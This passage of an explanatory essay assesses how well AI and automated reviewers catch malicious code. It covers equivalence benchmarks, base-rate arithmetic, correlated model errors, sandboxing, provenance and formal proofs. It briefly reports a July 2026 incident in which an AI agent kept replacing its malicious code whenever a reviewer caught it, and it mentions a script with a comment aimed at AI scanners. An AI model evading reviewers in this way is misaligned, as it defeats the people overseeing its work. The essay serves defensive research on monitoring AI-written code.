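| GPT-4.1-nano | 55.49% | 61.07% | 19.96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.93% | 22.67% | 3.09% |

The two strongest models answered the yes-or-no question almost perfectly. Mistral-Small-24B scored within about five points of them but named the cause of the difference only about half the time. A reviewer that detects a problem but attributes it to a harmless line could lead a programmer to change that line and leave the real problem in place.

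Longer chains of changes hurt the weaker models most. As the number of changes rose from one to five, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the yes-or-no question fell from 78.6% to 60.7%, while Qwen3-235B's stayed above 99%. When asked to name the change that altered the program's behaviour, Mistral-Small-24B fell from 94.0% to 34.9%, but GPT-OSS-120B fell only from 100% to 98.2%. Harmless edits therefore distracted the weaker models but had little effect on the strong ones.

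As the number of changes grew, every model almost always failed to list them all. GPT-OSS-120B succeeded 99.2% of the time after one change and 1.1% after five. An answer counts as wrong if any step is wrong or misplaced, so a model could identify most of the changes and still fail. A reviewer seldom needs the full history, so the second task is a better guide to how useful a model would be.

Step-by-step reasoning raised the share of cases in which Qwen3-235B named the altering change from 43.5% to 93.5%. A model that answers immediately may therefore be a much poorer reviewer than the same model when it reasons first.

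The scores of 78% on *EquiBench* and 99% on *SCRBench* are not comparable as a measure of progress. *SCRBench* uses short functions and small local edits, which *EquiBench* had considered too simple to test strong models. It also labels pairs as equivalent based on a limited set of tests. The results show that good models can recognise a short function after someone has edited it, but they give little evidence about whether models can recognise the same behaviour in two programs written separately.

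Oza and colleagues tested that harder case with pairs of correct solutions to the same contest problem, written by different people. GPT-5.1 recognised only 50% to 57% of these pairs as equivalent, even before the researchers made any changes, while GPT-4o recognised about 73%. GPT-5.1 answered more often that two programs differed, and it was better at separating a right solution from a wrong one, doing so correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 67% for GPT-4o.

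Some of those answers may have been defensible. The models did not see the problem description, which says what inputs a solution must handle, and the prompt asked about equivalence in general. Someone comparing the loop and the formula without knowing that `n` is always positive would be right to call them different. A prompt about equivalence should therefore state which inputs the programs must handle.

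GPT-5.1 found subtle faults more easily. When the researchers took two identical programs and changed the behaviour of at least one, it detected the difference in 93% of pairs. GPT-4o detected it in 81%, and the small model Mistral-7B in only 0.2%.

### Comparing two programs and reviewing one

Clone detectors and equivalence checkers compare two programs, but a reviewer often has only one, with no trusted original or known malicious version. How well these results apply to code review depends on what the reviewer can use as a reference.

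Clone detection matches code review most closely when a submitted change should leave behaviour alone, such as a tidier version of an existing function. The reviewer can normalize both versions, and any difference that remains needs an explanation. *SCRBench* suggests that a strong model would do this well for short functions. Most changes, though, are meant to add or repair something, so the old and new versions should differ. A verdict of "not equivalent" does not distinguish the intended difference from a harmful one.

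If the reviewer has a known malicious program, the task resembles malware detection as Dalla Preda and colleagues define it. Clone detectors may be unreliable for this task, since many that did well on the original pairs missed the same clones once researchers had rewritten one program in each pair. The benchmarks also compare whole functions or short programs. Harmful code may take up only a few lines of a large program, in which case a similarity score mostly reflects the harmless code around it.

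High similarity to trusted code does not show that code is safe either. The averaging function with `>=` in place of `>` is a Type-3 clone of the correct version, so a good clone detector should report the pair as clones even though the altered function is wrong.

A clone detector matches code against known examples without trying to understand it, so it has nothing to match when the harmful behaviour is new. A reviewer can work out what the code does, for example by tracing the arguments of builtin calls. Poor clone detection is therefore weaker evidence that such a reviewer would miss harmful code than that a reviewer who looks for familiar patterns would miss it.

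A reviewer with a clear specification can also have another programmer or model write a second program from it for comparison. The reviewer then runs both programs on many inputs, much as Liang and colleagues did, but investigates every disagreement. With the adding function, the loop and the formula would give different results for an input of −2, and the reviewer would then need to ask whether negative numbers are allowed. The method still misses harm that appears only on untested inputs, and it works less well if both programs contain the same mistake, which is more likely when the same model writes both.

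## What a clean result from structure-only review is worth

When a structure-only reviewer finds nothing wrong with a change, three numbers determine how likely the change is to be malicious anyway. The base rate b is the share of all submitted changes that are malicious. The detection rate d is the share of malicious changes that the reviewer flags, and the false positive rate f is the share of harmless changes that it flags. A change that passes is malicious with probability:

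b(1 − d) / [b(1 − d) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

### A worked example

The closest available figures for d and f are Quesma's BinaryAudit results for Gemini 3.1 Pro (49% and 17%) and GPT-5.2-Codex (46% and zero). They come from compiled programs, so rates for normalized source code could be quite different.

Suppose that a project receives 100,000 changes and that 100 of them are malicious. This base rate of 0.10% is invented. Reviewers with the two sets of rates would give these results:

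| | 49% detection, 17% false positives | 46% detection, no false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious changes caught | 49 | 46 |
| Malicious changes missed | 51 | 54 |
| False alarms | 16,983 | 0 |
| Changes that pass | 82,968 | 99,954 |
| Chance that a passed change is malicious | 0.061% | 0.054% |

Before review, the chance that a change was malicious was 0.10%. When malicious changes are this rare, a clean result multiplies that chance by about (1 − d)/(1 − f), where d is the share of malicious changes the reviewer catches and f is the share of harmless changes it flags. This factor is 0.61 for one reviewer and 0.54 for the other, so a clean result from either removes less than half of the risk. To cut the risk to a tenth, a reviewer with no false positives would have to catch 90% of malicious changes.

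False alarms also make the reviewer's warnings less useful. With a false positive rate of 17%, only about one alarm in 350 is real, and someone has to examine all 17,032 alarms. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) traces this problem to a 2000 paper by Stefan Axelsson, who argued that intrusion detection needs a low false alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. The right-hand column shows no false positives, but it is based on a small number of clean programs. If the true false positive rate were 1%, the reviewer would raise 999 false alarms alongside its 46 real ones.

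One study of public software suggests that the invented base rate is at least plausible. *MalGuard* (2025) ran a detector on all 64,348 packages uploaded over about five and a half weeks to PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. It flagged 144, and human reviewers confirmed that 113 were malicious, or about 0.18% of all uploads. The other 31 were false alarms, mostly demonstrations that used suspicious functions harmlessly. The true share of malicious packages could be higher, since nobody checked the ones that passed.

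The rate of malicious code in strangers' uploads to PyPI is a poor guide to the rate for an AI agent working inside a company. The agent's rate could be much lower or much higher. If 10% of an agent's changes were malicious, 6.4% of the changes that passed the reviewer in the left-hand column would still be malicious.

### Authors who know the reviewer

An average detection rate can greatly overstate how often a reviewer will catch an author who knows what it misses. Suppose there are ten ways to write a harmful change and the reviewer recognises five of them. It will catch half of the authors who choose at random, but none who know which five it misses and choose one of those.

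*Strategic Classification* (2015) models this situation as a two-player game. One player publishes a classifier, and the other studies it and can change its own input before that input is classified. According to the paper, keeping the classifier secret is not a reliable defence, because details can leak and outsiders can often learn how it works from its outputs. Outsiders can learn even more from a code reviewer that explains every rejection.

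A reviewer can reduce this advantage by remembering earlier attempts. In the July 2026 incident, the agent replaced its malicious code each time a reader caught it. A reviewer that judged each version on its own would have ignored its best evidence, since one confirmed attempt makes malice much more likely in everything else the same author submits.

Most of the malware researchers use to test detectors comes from people who had little reason to hide it. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, tested 11 tools on 6,420 malicious packages from npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages. They found that 80.3% of the malware used no evasion technique, which they attribute to the lack of compulsory scanning before publication. Compulsory review would give attackers a reason to use evasion techniques more often.

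Tests with simple planted bugs can mislead too. Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, had five models review 100 such bugs and 50 real changes from open-source projects. The best model's F1 score was 0.847 on the planted bugs and 0.066 on the real changes, which were about 20 times longer. The gap is probably exaggerated, because the researchers took the lines changed by each real repair as the correct answer, and such changes can include formatting and unrelated edits. (One of the three works for a company that makes a code review tool.)

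### What a second reviewer adds

If two reviewers each miss 51% of malicious changes and their mistakes are independent, only 26% get past both. A second reviewer with exactly the same blind spots as the first catches nothing new, but can still add false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly flags 17% of harmless changes and these errors are independent, at least one reviewer will flag about 31% of harmless changes.

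Language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend and warns that shared errors could weaken panels of model judges.

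Those questions did not involve code review, but a study of programming found a similar pattern. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which programmers independently wrote the same missile-defence program. Coding agents produced 48 versions good enough to test, and the researchers ran each on a million random inputs. Two or more versions failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

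A majority vote among three versions still lowered the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed. This is encouraging for accidental mistakes on random inputs, but less so for malicious code, whose author can look for the cases that all the reviewers get wrong.

Studies of vulnerability detection also give mixed results. *Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection* (2025) found that each of five models caught some flaws that the others missed. In *Diverse LLMs vs. Vulnerabilities* (2025), however, most individual models detected vulnerable code better than a vote among all ten. The vote needed broad agreement, but only two models recognised one real filesystem flaw. None of the five models that Kumar and colleagues tested found anything in 19 of the 150 samples.

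Guo and colleagues conclude that a second tool helps only if the extra malware it catches outweighs the false alarms it adds. Adding a different kind of evidence may therefore be more useful than adding another model that reads the same normalized code.

### Reading the original text as well

Normalized code contains no information that the original lacks, because a normalizer produces it from the original. The only reason to normalize is therefore that names and comments might mislead the reader.

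But misleading wording is also evidence. Suppose a function named `count_above` returns an average. A reader of the original can see that either the name or the code is wrong, while a structure-only reviewer sees only code that computes an average. Deleting the comment aimed at AI scanners in the GuardBreaker script would have removed one of the clearest signs of bad intent.

A program's stated purpose matters because harmless and malicious programs often make the same calls. Guo and colleagues call this the capability-intent gap. For example, the same JavaScript function can start a routine build script or give an attacker control of the machine. The most accurate tool in their study, IntelGuard, retrieves reports of known malware and asks a language model whether a package's behaviour matches its stated purpose. Another tool used the same model to judge the code alone, and its malware detection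 rate was 49 percentage points lower. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to the retrieved reports, so the result doesn't show how much the stated purpose helped by itself.

Grasso, Liguori and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection via Representation-Aware Logical Ensemble*, trained small models on three representations of the same C and C++ functions: source code without comments, syntax trees and control-flow graphs. The best source-code model had an F1 score of 0.73. The best scores for syntax trees were 0.71 with names and literal values and 0.67 without them, so the structure of the code still carried much of the useful information after these were removed.

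The study then combined three models. Its rule flagged a function if the source-code model did, or if the syntax-tree and control-flow models both did. The share of flaws found rose from 74% for source code alone to 79%. Reported precision also rose, from 0.72 to 0.77. But the rule keeps every false alarm from the source-code model, so on a single test set precision could have risen only to about 0.74. The benefit of combining the models is therefore uncertain.

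Normalization seems most useful as a first view. A reviewer could describe what the normalized code does before seeing the original, and a separate reader could then compare that description with the original's names, comments and stated purpose. A mismatch would be a reason to investigate, but reassuring text should never override a concern about the structure. This process still uses the evidence in the wording, but gives the code's author less chance to talk the reviewer out of a correct judgement. It requires a second reading and produces some false alarms, because honest programmers also leave comments out of date.

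A careful reader of the averaging function could tell that `>=` is wrong, because the docstring refers to readings that "exceed a floor". But an author who writes both the docstring and the code can change "exceed" to "reach" so that the two match, and then only a specification from someone else would expose the error.

### Running the code

Running a program in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage, shows what it does on particular inputs. This can reveal the target of a call that the program computes as it runs, even when the target may be impossible to identify from the text. It can also expose harmful code outside the files that a normalizer reads. Slow remote logins exposed such code in XZ Utils.

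A sandbox cannot reveal behaviour that never occurs during the test. A backdoor that responds only to one secret key would look harmless to a tester without the key, and some malware checks whether it is in a test environment. Guo and colleagues found such malware the hardest to catch, with an average detection rate of 51.7% across their tools.

Ordinary tests also miss many accidental errors. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 repair 500 real software problems, and its repairs passed every hidden test for 85.0% of them. Other models then searched for inputs on which those repairs behaved differently from the known correct ones. This search lowered the share of problems with an accepted repair to 58.2%, which means that nearly a third of the repairs that had passed the tests were rejected.

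### Limits on access

Access limits prevent some kinds of harm even when reviewers miss the code that would cause it. The averaging function needs no files or network connection. If the system that runs it blocks both, the function cannot delete a record or send one elsewhere. In the worked example, the limits would leave the 51 missed changes in place but reduce the damage they could do.

Many package systems impose few such limits. Guo and colleagues explain that npm automatically runs a package's installation scripts with all the user's privileges. Only 2.2% of packages declare these scripts, so restricting the scripts would affect few packages directly.

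Limiting a program's access does not prevent harm within the access it still has. Computing the faulty average requires no more access than computing the correct one. A program that deletes a clinic's old records needs permission to delete files, and limiting it to one folder would not protect the newer records in that folder.

For example, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) proved in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* that a sandboxed program in xv6, a small teaching operating system, cannot change any files except those already open to it when it starts. The program can still print anything on the screen, so it could show the user false information.

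### Tracing code to its source

Provenance records show who wrote the software, which source files went into it and who built it. A reproducible build lets other people compile the same source and check that they get the same program, byte for byte. Together, these checks can detect someone replacing a program after review. A Quesma press release describes a recent case in which state-sponsored attackers hijacked the text editor Notepad++ and replaced legitimate files. The structure of the reviewed source code would not have revealed this.

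Provenance can also show that a review was incomplete. Guo and colleagues found that code-only analysis tools could not detect 21% of the npm malware, because the attack was elsewhere, such as in a package's configuration file. A list of everything that went into a release would show that such files were unreviewed.

Reproducible builds and authorship records don't help when an authorised author openly submits harmful code. The build will reproduce the harmful code, and the records will correctly name its author. Jia Tan was a legitimate maintainer of XZ Utils, so a valid signature from that account would not have shown that the code was safe. A reproducible build from the public source files could still have helped, because some of the backdoor's build instructions were only in the release packages.

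### Machine-checked proof

A machine-checked proof gives the strongest assurance about what a program does. Someone first writes a formal specification, which states the required behaviour mathematically. A proof checker such as Lean or Rocq then verifies every step of a proof that the program meets the specification on all permitted inputs. This is consistent with Rice's theorem because the checker can reject any program that comes without a proof.

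The specification could require the averaging function to count only readings strictly above the floor. There could then be no valid proof that the version with `>=` meets the specification, however harmless its structure looked. A proof also covers the rare inputs that a sandbox test might miss.

Such proofs used to take years of work. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took about 20 person-years, and verifying the CompCert compiler took about three. With AI agents writing proofs, Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified the xv6 kernel in 102 days, including the time to build their framework. The kernel has 6,657 lines of human-written code, and the proof has about 1.6 million lines. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6. The theorem applies to the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the tools that built it.

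Agents can also write both the program and its proof. F*'s *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming* describes a memory manager for the OCaml language with more than 100,000 lines of code and proof, all written by agents. Results on a wider range of software are less consistent. In *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), agents were given specifications for 43 multi-file projects and had to write code and verify it against them. The best agent completed 27 projects but proved none of the specifications in the hardest projects.

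A proof doesn't cover behaviour that the specification leaves out. A specification that describes only the average a function returns may allow the function to also send the readings it averages elsewhere. For instance, the main xv6 theorem does not rule out one program leaking data to another.

Writing a complete specification is hard even without malice. Ma and colleagues found that only 56% of specifications written by Claude Opus 4.8 passed an audit. Most of the others left part of the required behaviour unconstrained. The model solved about 95% of the problems when it was given a correct specification, but when it had to write its own, it did no better than with none. Ye and colleagues also found errors in specifications that people had already reviewed. If an AI agent writes the specification along with the code, the reviewer must therefore examine the specification as carefully as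 the program.

Verified software usually includes parts that the proof does not cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of lean-zip, a compression program that ten agents had written and verified. The tester removed the proofs and documentation so that Claude, the reviewing model, would not assume the code was correct. Claude then ran more than 105 million automated tests, which found no memory errors in the program's own code but found one in the Lean software that runs it. The tests also exposed a crash in the unverified code that reads archive files.

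Even the proof checker can be wrong. Openwall (2026) reports that in July 2026 someone published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers. Both Lean's own checker and a separately written one, Nanoda, accepted the false proof. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), the two checkers had unrelated flaws, but a single proof could exploit both. Developers have fixed both flaws. Independent checkers are still valuable because an accidental error is unlikely to get past two with different flaws, but an author who knows the flaws can write a false proof that both accept.
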